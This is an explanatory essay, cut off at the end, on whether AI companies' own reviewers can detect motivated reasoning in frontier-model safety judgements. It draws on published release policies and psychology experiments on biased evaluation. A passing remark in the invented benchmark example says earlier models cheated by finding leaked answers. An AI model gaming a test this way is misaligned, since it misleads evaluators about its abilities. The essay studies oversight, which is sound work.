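# Whether an organisation's own safety reviewers can detect its motivated reasoning

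## Who checks a safety judgement inside an AI company

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also judge whether those models are safe enough to use and sell. Their staff test the models and interpret the results, and their executives decide what happens next. Outside bodies take part in some of this work by agreement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that, as of September 2026, no law required developers to submit to third-party evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it to large developers.

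A company in this position may fall into motivated reasoning, in which people's wish for a particular conclusion influences the one they reach, usually without their noticing. It may also make an honest error, which doesn't come from such a wish. Either can lead to the same wrong statement in a report. When a wrong safety judgement could hurt people who had no part in making it, it matters most whether colleagues in the same organisation can detect motivated reasoning or whether that takes someone from outside.

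### What the company has to judge

A safety judgement is a decision about either whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold back.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

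Some thresholds depend on comparisons that can't be measured directly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a model can cross the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of such progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Someone then has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and how much of the difference is due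 to AI and how much to extra staff or computing power.

Anthropic (2026) announced in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A subjective assessment can still be correct, but the assessors' wishes can influence it more easily than they can a clear measurement.

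Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, in which testers give a model questions or staged tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Mint reported in December 2024 that Newton Cheng of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, had launched a thousand copies of a model that October with instructions to hack into simulated targets. Companies also use other evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, consultation with experts, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

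### From test result to release decision

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process, already used in other dangerous industries, for basing decisions on evidence. The developer writes a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the developer. The author has to say what "safe enough" means, under what conditions the argument holds, why the system meets the standard and what evidence supports each step. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the standard at less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They then argue that the model could not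 do such harm even if it tried. They do not claim that this argument would suffice for a real model.

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the form of a safety case. The chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, so a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can name the claim that fails. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. It has four sub-claims, one of which draws on experience with earlier models.

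A risk report is an AI company's written assessment of the risk a model poses, with the evidence and reasoning behind it. It is usually broader than a single safety case. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and to explaining in each whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Critics of safety cases in older industries say the cases can give false assurance, because adequate ones are very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The objection is especially strong where motive is in question, because whoever writes a safety case sets out to argue for safety, and an orderly argument for a conclusion the writer wanted looks much like one for a conclusion that followed from the evidence. A reviewer has to enforce the burden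 of proof for it to help.

At Anthropic, under the version of the policy in force since July 2026, staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards and receive the report and the internal comments. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other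 companies' models already pose.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a team of internal safety leaders from across the company. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, as of April 2025, the group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

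An internal reviewer is a person or team on the organisation's staff who checks safety judgements made by others in the organisation. The Safety Advisory Group is an example. An external reviewer does the same from outside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a review in March 2026 of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had reviewed a pilot report of the same kind in October 2025. An embedded evaluator is an external reviewer who works inside the company with continuing access to staff, systems or records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced one such arrangement in September. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

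Under Anthropic's written rules, a report can still usually go from first draft to final decision without an external reviewer's verdict. The policy requires external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version also omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the conclusion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the first condition a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review, and Anthropic has sought some that its rules did not require.

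### Why anyone would doubt the answer

The people who make and check these judgements work for a company that gains from release. After tests in October 2024, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team was to tell the company's leaders and board whether an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to "AI Safety Level 3", Anthropic's label at the time for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Some of the protections for that level were not ready, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Mint that a model with that rating would therefore have to wait. The company's interest in avoiding a delay is a reason to check the team's answer, but not by itself a reason to think it wrong.

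Marius Hobbhahn, who was chief executive of Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models for their developers, described this worry in the same December 2024 article. "If there are no hard constraints, then it is easy to do motivated reasoning," he said. A company could reason, for example, that it has to cut the work a little short to stay in the race with others. Apollo had its own interest in the demand for outside testing. The remark also predates Anthropic's present system of risk reports and the first embedded evaluators, so it cannot be taken as a description of current practice.

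The difficulty he pointed to has persisted past that date, because the argument from the race can be a good one. Anthropic makes a version of it in its 2026 policy, saying that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. That may be true, but a company in a race would also like to believe it, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether the company accepted the argument because it is true or because it is convenient. As an extra check at this point, the board and the trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

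### What speaks for the insiders

Employees know things about a model that outsiders have to learn from them. Developers told Mint in 2024 that they had a special role in testing their own models because they understood them best. Anthropic has since argued, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports, that regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer does. Anthropic uses this comparison, which it admits is imperfect, to explain why it lets evaluators in, but the premise also suggests that insiders are better placed to spot problems. Someone who helped to train a model may recognise at once that a test was too easy, which a visitor may be unable to tell from the finished report.

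Many of these insiders also chose the work because they feared what AI could do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they believed OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Logan Graham, who ran the Frontier Red Team in 2024, had pitched the company on the need to work out the significant risks of AI as soon as possible. He told Mint that, in his experience, commercial pressure had never really clashed with Anthropic's safety commitments, though he allowed there might be "a psychological tension". His testimony has some value because he was closer to the decisions than any critic, but it cannot settle the matter, because people usually do not notice when their wishes influence their reasoning. Motivated reasoning can also count against release, since someone who has built a career on catastrophic risk may have personal reasons to find a model dangerous.

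The company stands to lose from an accident. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that models going rogue are "an actual business risk". Companies do sometimes accept a commercial disadvantage for the sake of safety. Anthropic held back its first model for more safety testing before releasing it in early 2023. More recently, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often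 only a few months apart.

These delays are evidence against the idea that commercial interest always wins, but they are weaker evidence about how well a company judges the safety of any particular model. The gain from a release is near and fairly certain, whereas the loss from an accident is distant, hard to estimate and partly borne by other people. A company can therefore sincerely fear accidents and still underestimate the chance that the model it is judging will cause one.

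### Noticing, saying and changing

Whether internal review works depends on whether insiders can notice bias in a colleague's judgement, whether they say so when they notice it, and whether saying so changes the decision. Evidence on one of these questions does not answer the others.

Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. But readers of the full report may share the author's assumptions, and perhaps the author's hopes. If they find a mistake, they still need some sign that the author would have treated the opposite result differently before they can call it motivated.

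Whether employees voice doubts about a safety judgement depends on the channels they have and what they risk by using them. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. However, the reporting channel is for non-compliance, and people can reach a biased judgement while following every step of the procedure. An outside firm's review, due about once a year, also covers procedure rather than the substance of the judgements. An employee who thinks a conclusion is too optimistic, but can't point to a broken rule, must rely mainly on the round of internal comments.

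The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive those comments before deciding, and the board and the trust see them afterwards. The comments do not bind the people who decide, and neither do the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A reviewer could therefore notice a bias and describe it accurately, and the release could still go ahead. But overruling a reviewer does not prove that the executive was biased. The executive may have had better information, or may have accepted the reviewer's estimate of the risk and thought it worth taking.

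## What motivated reasoning is and what traces it leaves

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case seems to hold. Researchers still treat her article as a starting point. She counted as a motive any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, which would include wanting to keep a product on schedule or wanting to have been right last year.

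### How a wish affects reasoning

The bias comes in while the person is looking for reasons. Most people know things that point both ways on a question that matters to them, and what they want to be true affects which of these they remember. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember her successes more readily than her failures, and may work out a theory of why someone with her personality should succeed. Her memories can be accurate and her theory plausible, but she doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she might have argued for the opposite if she had wanted it to be true. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

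A wish can also affect the choice of method. In one puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants are told how reliable the witness is and what share of cabs are green, then estimate the probability that the cab was green. Most people ignore the share of green cabs. Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked some participants to answer as though they were the green cab company's lawyer. These participants used the share, and gave considerably lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Using the share is correct, so the role led them to a better method, though not because the method was better.

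Kunda noted that this experiment did not establish whether the "lawyers" would have used the share of green cabs just as readily if green cabs had been common and using their share had hurt the client. If they would have, the role had made them think harder rather than more selectively.

Evidence limits how far people can reason toward the conclusion they want. In an experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, participants read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In one version caffeine sped up the disease's progress, and in the other it slowed it. Heavy caffeine consumers were less persuaded by the first version, and light consumers by the second. Those who got the unwelcome version listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods less sound. But they still rated the strong parts of the study above the weak parts.

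A safety team would probably also accept an unambiguous result, whatever it had hoped for. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research, notes that motivated reasoning seems particularly common where information is ambiguous. So it matters that Anthropic found its judgements about automated research becoming more subjective.

Wanting to get the answer right can make people reason more carefully, but careful reasoning can still be slanted. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully if they learned of this before they saw the evidence, but not if they learned of it afterwards, just before they gave their judgement. Kunda cites a study in which participants read arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. Those who cared more about the issue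 thought about both sides more thoroughly, but they also had a higher share of unfavourable thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with. They held more extreme views to begin with, so the study is only suggestive. Still, a reviewer can't treat a long and detailed risk report as proof that nobody slanted it.

### One-sided scrutiny

One-sided scrutiny means checking unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested for it in experiments they published in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of two of them. In one, Ditto and Lopez told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that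 green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result than those who hoped for no change.

In the other experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about the student, one at a time, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. The information was very unfavourable. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going in search of something favourable.

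The participants' preferences affected when they stopped looking, and that alone can change a result a good deal, even if nobody misreads a strip or a card. Suppose a noisy test of an AI model gives a reassuring result half the time by chance. A team accepts the first reassuring result but repeats the test after a worrying one, up to three runs in all. It will get a reassuring result seven times in eight, because it accepts bad news only after three worrying results in a row, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

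People can also apply different standards to evidence they have already seen. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) with 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred crime and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates in different states, and the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted the penalty. Half the students read that the comparison between states had found deterrence, and the other half read that the before-and-after comparison had.

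The students gave higher ratings to whichever study agreed with them, regardless of its method. One supporter of the death penalty, who read that a comparison between states had found evidence of deterrence, praised the careful selection of states. Another supporter, who read that the same comparison had found the opposite, said the selection was flawed.

Criticisms that people find this way may well be right. MacCoun also describes an experiment by Mahoney (1977), who gave specialists in behaviour modification one of five versions of a research paper with identical methods but different results. The specialists rated the methods more highly when the results supported their own views. By accident, the paper also contained a typing error that mattered technically, and specialists who had received unwelcome results were significantly more likely to catch it. A reviewer can therefore confirm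 every correction a safety team made and still miss a bias, because mistakes that suited the team may remain in results that nobody checked.

### Lies, honest errors and prior beliefs

Suppose a company reports that its model can't break into a well-defended network, and this turns out to be false. The report's author may have lied, knowing that the model had done it. The author may have made an honest error because a fault in the test software stopped the model from using its tools. Or the author may have seen a dozen earlier models fail at the task and sincerely attributed this model's one success to luck. An author engaged in motivated reasoning also believes the success was luck, but would have taken it seriously if that had not meant delaying the release.

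An error is motivated if the author would not have made it with the same information and prior beliefs but a different wish. A reviewer can rarely observe this directly. A lie may leave a gap between what the author wrote and what the author's messages or test logs show. A quick correction does not show that the original error was innocent. Honest authors usually correct an error once someone points it out, but motivated authors may too, because people give way to evidence they can't refute.

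Prior belief is harder to rule out, because it can make one-sided scrutiny sensible. Suppose an evaluator thinks, from experience, that there is a 5% chance a model has a certain dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of the models that don't. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would have the ability, and 45 of those would test positive. Of the other 950, 95 would test positive by mistake. So 95 of the 140 positive results, or 68%, would be wrong, compared with only 5 of the 860 negative results.

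An evaluator with nothing at stake would be right to recheck the positive result first. In safety work the negative result may deserve a check too, because missing a dangerous ability can do far more harm than a false alarm. But the evaluator's closer scrutiny of the positive result doesn't show that they were influenced by what they wanted to find. Edwards and Smith (1996) regarded it as widely accepted that people scrutinise information more closely when it conflicts with what they already believe. In an experiment that MacCoun summarises, Koehler (1993) gave participants beliefs about two invented issues and then showed them studies. Participants rated the studies more favourably when the studies agreed with those beliefs, although they seem to have had nothing to gain from either answer.

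### Separating motive from belief

In the 1970s, some psychologists argued that prior beliefs could explain the results of every experiment offered as evidence of motivated reasoning. Kunda agreed that many of the studies could be explained this way. Smokers, for example, were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but they may have thought smoking less dangerous before they read it.

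To deal with the problem in her own work, she had participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as women. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. The doubts seemed to follow what people stood to lose rather than what they had believed beforehand. This is fairly good evidence of a motive, though it depends on men and women having started with the same beliefs.

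Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raised the objection again about two common research designs. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same methods to everyone but vary whether the conclusion suits the reader's politics. In "party cues", they present the same information but vary whether it is attributed to a source the reader supports or opposes. Random assignment should make the groups alike at the start. But a difference between them can be attributed to a motive only if the change of conclusion or source affects participants' reasoning through that motive alone. Tappin and colleagues argue that in these designs the change often alters other things as well.

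Reversing a study's conclusion changes both how welcome the study is and how well it fits everything else the reader has learned. Similarly, a reader may doubt a rival party's claim out of dislike, or because that party has been wrong before. The objection applies outside politics too. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so some of those who waited for Ditto and Lopez's strip to turn green may have been surprised by the result, whether or not they were also unwilling to accept it.

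An experiment can get round this by changing what people wish for without changing the information they have. The cab puzzle did so, because playing the lawyer told participants nothing new about the cab. In an experiment by Marks (1951), children knew the proportion of picture cards in a pack and said whether they expected to draw one. More of them expected a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. A fuller design would also vary which conclusion the evidence favoured, to test whether people with the same wish used a method when it helped their side and dropped it when it didn't. The cab experiment did not include this comparison.

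When researchers can't assign people a wish, they can try to measure it. Celniker and Ditto (2024), whose study Hutmacher and colleagues describe, asked participants whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of an invented study, and only some of them knew its results. The ratings from those who didn't know the results give a baseline, since the results couldn't have influenced them. In the experiment, prior beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased judgements. But Hutmacher and colleagues warn that measuring the two separately may not be enough to disentangle them, since people may believe something partly because they want it to be true.

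A safety team may likewise be unable to tell whether its confidence that a model is harmless comes from years of evidence or from years of hoping for that answer, especially as people tend to overlook their own biases (the "bias blind spot"). A company is unlikely to test for this by paying half its evaluators for release and the other half for delay, but it can hide safety test results from the people who check whether those tests were sound.

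### An invented example: 52 tasks out of 100

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of 100 tasks. Its new model solves 52. The team suspects that some tasks are faulty, so it inspects the 52 that the model solved and finds five flawed, perhaps because the model could find the answers in its files. It discards those five and reports a score of 47 out of 95, or 49.5%, which is just under the threshold.

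A reviewer rechecks the five discarded tasks and agrees that all of them should have been discarded. But nobody has inspected the 48 tasks that the model failed. Some of these may be flawed too, for instance because the marking software rejected correct answers. Five of the 52 inspected tasks were flawed, which is just under 10%. If the failed tasks have flaws at about the same rate, four or five of the 48 should be flawed. Discarding five failed tasks as well would put the model back over the threshold.

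| Tasks the team inspects | Tasks it discards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52 of 100 = 52.0% |
| Solved tasks only | 5 | 47 of 95 = 49.5% |
| Solved and failed tasks | 10 | 47 of 90 = 52.2% |
| Failed tasks only | 5 | 52 of 95 = 54.7% |

Each discard was justified, and only the choice of which tasks to inspect shows the slant. If the team had found and discarded even one flawed task among the failures, the score would have risen to 47 out of 94, or exactly 50%. The failed tasks might have no flaws, in which case 49.5% would stand. The team could settle this by inspecting them, preferably without knowing which tasks the model had solved.

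A reviewer would want to know when the team decided to inspect only the solved tasks. If it decided after seeing the score of 52, the reviewer would ask whether it would have done the same after a score of 48. If it had planned the inspection before the test, because earlier models had cheated by finding leaked answers, the score would still be misleading, but the team would have made an honest error in design.

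Real inspections are often one-sided because reviewers look where they expect to find faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that companies had used to compare their models. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the problems examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests are a likely reason for models to keep failing a problem, so selecting these problems isn't evidence of motive. But because of that selection, the 59.4% can't be taken as the rate for the whole set.

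### Why a record says more than a single case

A reviewer can learn very little from one borderline decision in favour of release, since someone with no preference could easily have made it. A run of such decisions is more informative. Suppose a company has made eight close calls about safety, and all eight favoured release. If each was equally likely to go either way, the probability of this is (½)⁸, or 1 in 256.

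This figure holds only if someone identified the calls as close before knowing how they came out. A reviewer who searches a hundred past decisions for suspicious ones can probably find eight that favoured release. The calls must also be independent. If all eight relied on the same estimate of how much the model could help an attacker, they are in effect one decision, and the probability is one half. The calls must also be evenly balanced. If each had a 70% chance of favouring release on its merits, all eight would do so about one time in 17 (0.7⁸ is roughly 0.058). Real decisions will seldom meet these conditions exactly, so 1 in 256 is better treated as a reason to look further than as a measurement.

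It is also not the probability that the company is unbiased, which a reviewer can estimate only with some idea of how common bias is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies lean towards release and decide close calls that way 90% of the time. About 43 of them would favour release in all eight calls, since 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. Of the other 900, between three and four would do so by chance. A company with this record would therefore have about a 92% chance of leaning towards release. After a single call for release, the chance would be only 17%.

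Even a strong record of this kind shows a lean but not its cause. A team that sincerely believed its models were harmless would also tend to decide close calls in favour of release. As in the experiments, better evidence of a motive would come from cases where the wish changed but the beliefs did not. For example, a reviewer might find that the same team approved borderline models when a launch date was near and held back similar ones when no date had been set.

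Knowing what the team stood to gain is a poor substitute for this kind of comparison. MacCoun was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists sponsored by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking was addictive and caused lung cancer.

### Traces to look for

Reviewers can't observe a wish, so they have to look for its effects on the work. Four traces are worth checking for, but each can also have an innocent cause.

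- One-sided checking: the team inspected or reran the results it disliked and accepted the ones it liked. A reviewer needs a record of everything the team checked, because a list of discarded tasks won't show which tasks nobody examined. Prior belief can produce the same pattern, as can a search for one particular kind of fault.

- Early stopping: the team finished testing when it got a reassuring answer, but carried on after a worrying one. Comparing the number of runs that followed each kind of result would show this, particularly if the team had written down in advance how many it meant to do. A shortage of time or money can also end testing early, but it should cut off worrying results as often as reassuring ones.

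- Criteria changed after the results: the team altered the threshold, the method of scoring or the standard of comparison once it had seen the score. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of people who judge a politician they dislike by how politicians should behave, and one they like by how other politicians actually behave. A safety team could likewise switch from asking whether its model is safe to asking whether it is worse than a rival's. The new criterion may be an improvement, so the reviewer has to ask whether the team would have adopted it if it had made the result look worse. Dated drafts can show a sudden change, but a gradual one is harder to spot.

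- Errors that lean one way: most of the mistakes in a report, or in a series of reports, favour the same conclusion. Unrelated honest errors should fall on both sides, although a single faulty tool can produce many that point the same way. Reviewers also have to search equally hard for errors in both directions. Mahoney's specialists were more likely to notice a mistake in a paper whose results they disliked, so a reviewer who distrusts the company may find mostly the errors that favour release and overlook the others.

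## Whether colleagues see a bias that its owner misses

Someone has to look for these traces, and inside an AI company that is usually a colleague of the author. The argument that colleagues are well placed to do it has two premises:

- People seldom notice bias in their own reasoning.
- People judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

If both are true, a colleague should be able to catch a bias that the author misses, provided the colleague doesn't want the same conclusion. If they both hope that a model will fall below a capability threshold, the colleague may be as easily satisfied as the author was.

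### The bias blind spot

People who overlook their own biases may still notice bias in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly eight biases affected them and the average American. One example was taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Students at a selective university might be right that they are less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, at 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought themselves less biased than the other travellers.

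However, the students rated themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues think this is because people notice such failings, if only after a deadline has passed, whereas a biased judgement feels like seeing things as they are. A safety evaluator may never get such clear evidence of a mistake, because a model can be dangerous without causing an accident.

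Describing a bias to people who had just shown it did little to make them admit it. In another of the studies, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24% of the 79 thought they would score lower on an objective measure, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

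The researchers also tested whether people could see a bias in someone else that they missed in themselves. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid. The students in these pairs then looked at both sets of answers and rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57. When they rated a "self-protective" tendency instead, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

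Most of the difference came from the students with good scores, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. Those with bad scores gave nearly equal ratings, 3.60 and 3.40. Pronin and colleagues paired students only with someone who had the opposite result, and their theory suggests that pairs with matching results would notice less bias. They argue that people take their own view to be what the facts show, and so suspect bias when someone disagrees. Two evaluators who both think a model is safe have no disagreement to make them suspicious. An evaluator who does disagree may be too quick to see bias, since the other person may be right.

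### Judging someone else's argument

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed an "argumentative theory" of reasoning, in which people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's attempts to persuade them. This would explain why people produce one-sided and often weak arguments. It takes less effort to offer a quick argument and improve it when someone objects than to perfect it beforehand. Listeners have a reason to check what they hear because they risk being misled. If the theory is right, someone drafting a risk report alone is missing the objections that would normally improve the argument.

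Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people are stricter with others' arguments by having them judge their own without knowing it. The 237 online participants solved five logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem the researchers had switched the two, so that the participant's real answer and argument appeared as the other person's.

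Just over half the participants later said they had noticed a switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected the argument that was really their own. They rejected 42 of the 64 arguments for wrong answers (66%) and 18 of the 44 arguments for right answers (41%).

In a second experiment, 174 participants gave quick, intuitive answers and then had to justify them. Most kept their answers, and they were about as likely to give up a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). Participants then saw one of their own arguments presented as someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers, but only 43% of those for right ones.

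So writing out their reasons did almost nothing to help people find their own mistakes, but reading the same reasons in the belief that they were someone else's helped a good deal. This strongly supports having a second reader, though these readers still accepted about a third of the bad arguments and rejected about four in ten of the good ones. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also raised the possibility that some of the people analysed may not have been paying much attention, since the analysis left out those who noticed the switch, and they tended to have done well on the problems.

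The switch also changed two things. Participants who missed it thought that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer, so they were judging an argument for a conclusion they believed they had rejected. Trouche and colleagues say that people tend to check an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, even if someone else wrote it. Earlier research they cite also found that people are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they agree with the conclusion. The premise that people judge others more strictly is therefore too broad, because they are stricter when they disagree. A colleague who already believes that a model is safe may be as lenient with the team's argument as the team was.

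Personal trust may matter less. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predicted that respect for a speaker would affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how they judged it once they had made that effort. They describe an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they strongly trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect their judgements. If this is also true at work, a reviewer who respects a report's author can still judge the report well, as long as that respect doesn't lead them to read it quickly. But the experiment didn't test what happens when readers want an argument's conclusion to be true.

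### When the reviewer wants the same answer

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran experiments on how having a stake changes people's reading of the same evidence. Pairs of participants took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and predicted the award made by a judge who had read the same material. Participants earned money or course credit if their prediction was close, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Even so, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants' on average. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute this difference to selective evaluation of the evidence.

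In one version, participants read the file before they learned which side they would represent. Their predictions showed no self-serving bias, and they settled more easily. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this comparison and again found that people settled less often if they knew their side before reading. The effect was much smaller than in the original experiment, and one of their statistical analyses gave more support to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success. In their data, the effect came entirely from how participants weighed the legal arguments.

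No plaintiff in these experiments checked another plaintiff's prediction, which would have been closer to a review by a colleague with the same stake. But there is little reason to expect that a second plaintiff would have corrected the first, because both would have read the file with the same side in mind.

Adding more reviewers with the same wish would not solve this. Suppose someone with no stake would estimate a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Employees hope it has not, which lowers their estimates by 10 percentage points. Each estimate also has a personal error, typically 10 points in either direction. If the personal errors are independent, averaging 25 estimates reduces the personal part to about 2 points (10 ÷ √25), but the shared error stays at 10. The average will be close to 20%, and a second group of 25 employees will probably get almost the same figure. Their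 agreement would look like confirmation, although both groups made the same mistake.

With the 200 employees who are to see Anthropic's full risk report, the personal error would fall below 1 point, but the shared error would still be 10 points. A large readership is more useful for finding specific faults, because only one reader needs to spot a broken test, and the others can then check it.

A simple exercise did reduce the bias in the lawsuit experiment. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the experiment with 49 pairs of business students. In 23 pairs, both students read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the other 26. One of the 23 pairs failed to settle,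 compared with nine of the 26.

In an earlier experiment, Babcock and Loewenstein had only told people about the bias, which made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune, much like Pronin's students. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* reports that writing an essay from the other side's point of view didn't work either, and that listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit", which is a smaller effect than the 1997 figures suggest.

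Authors may therefore be able to correct some of their own bias before a colleague sees the work. A safety team that has to write down why its score might be too low could well think of the tasks it never inspected. However, the students' lists were private, so nothing they wrote could be used against them. An evaluator whose list goes to the chief executive, or into a published report, has a reason to leave things out.

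### Whether expertise protects

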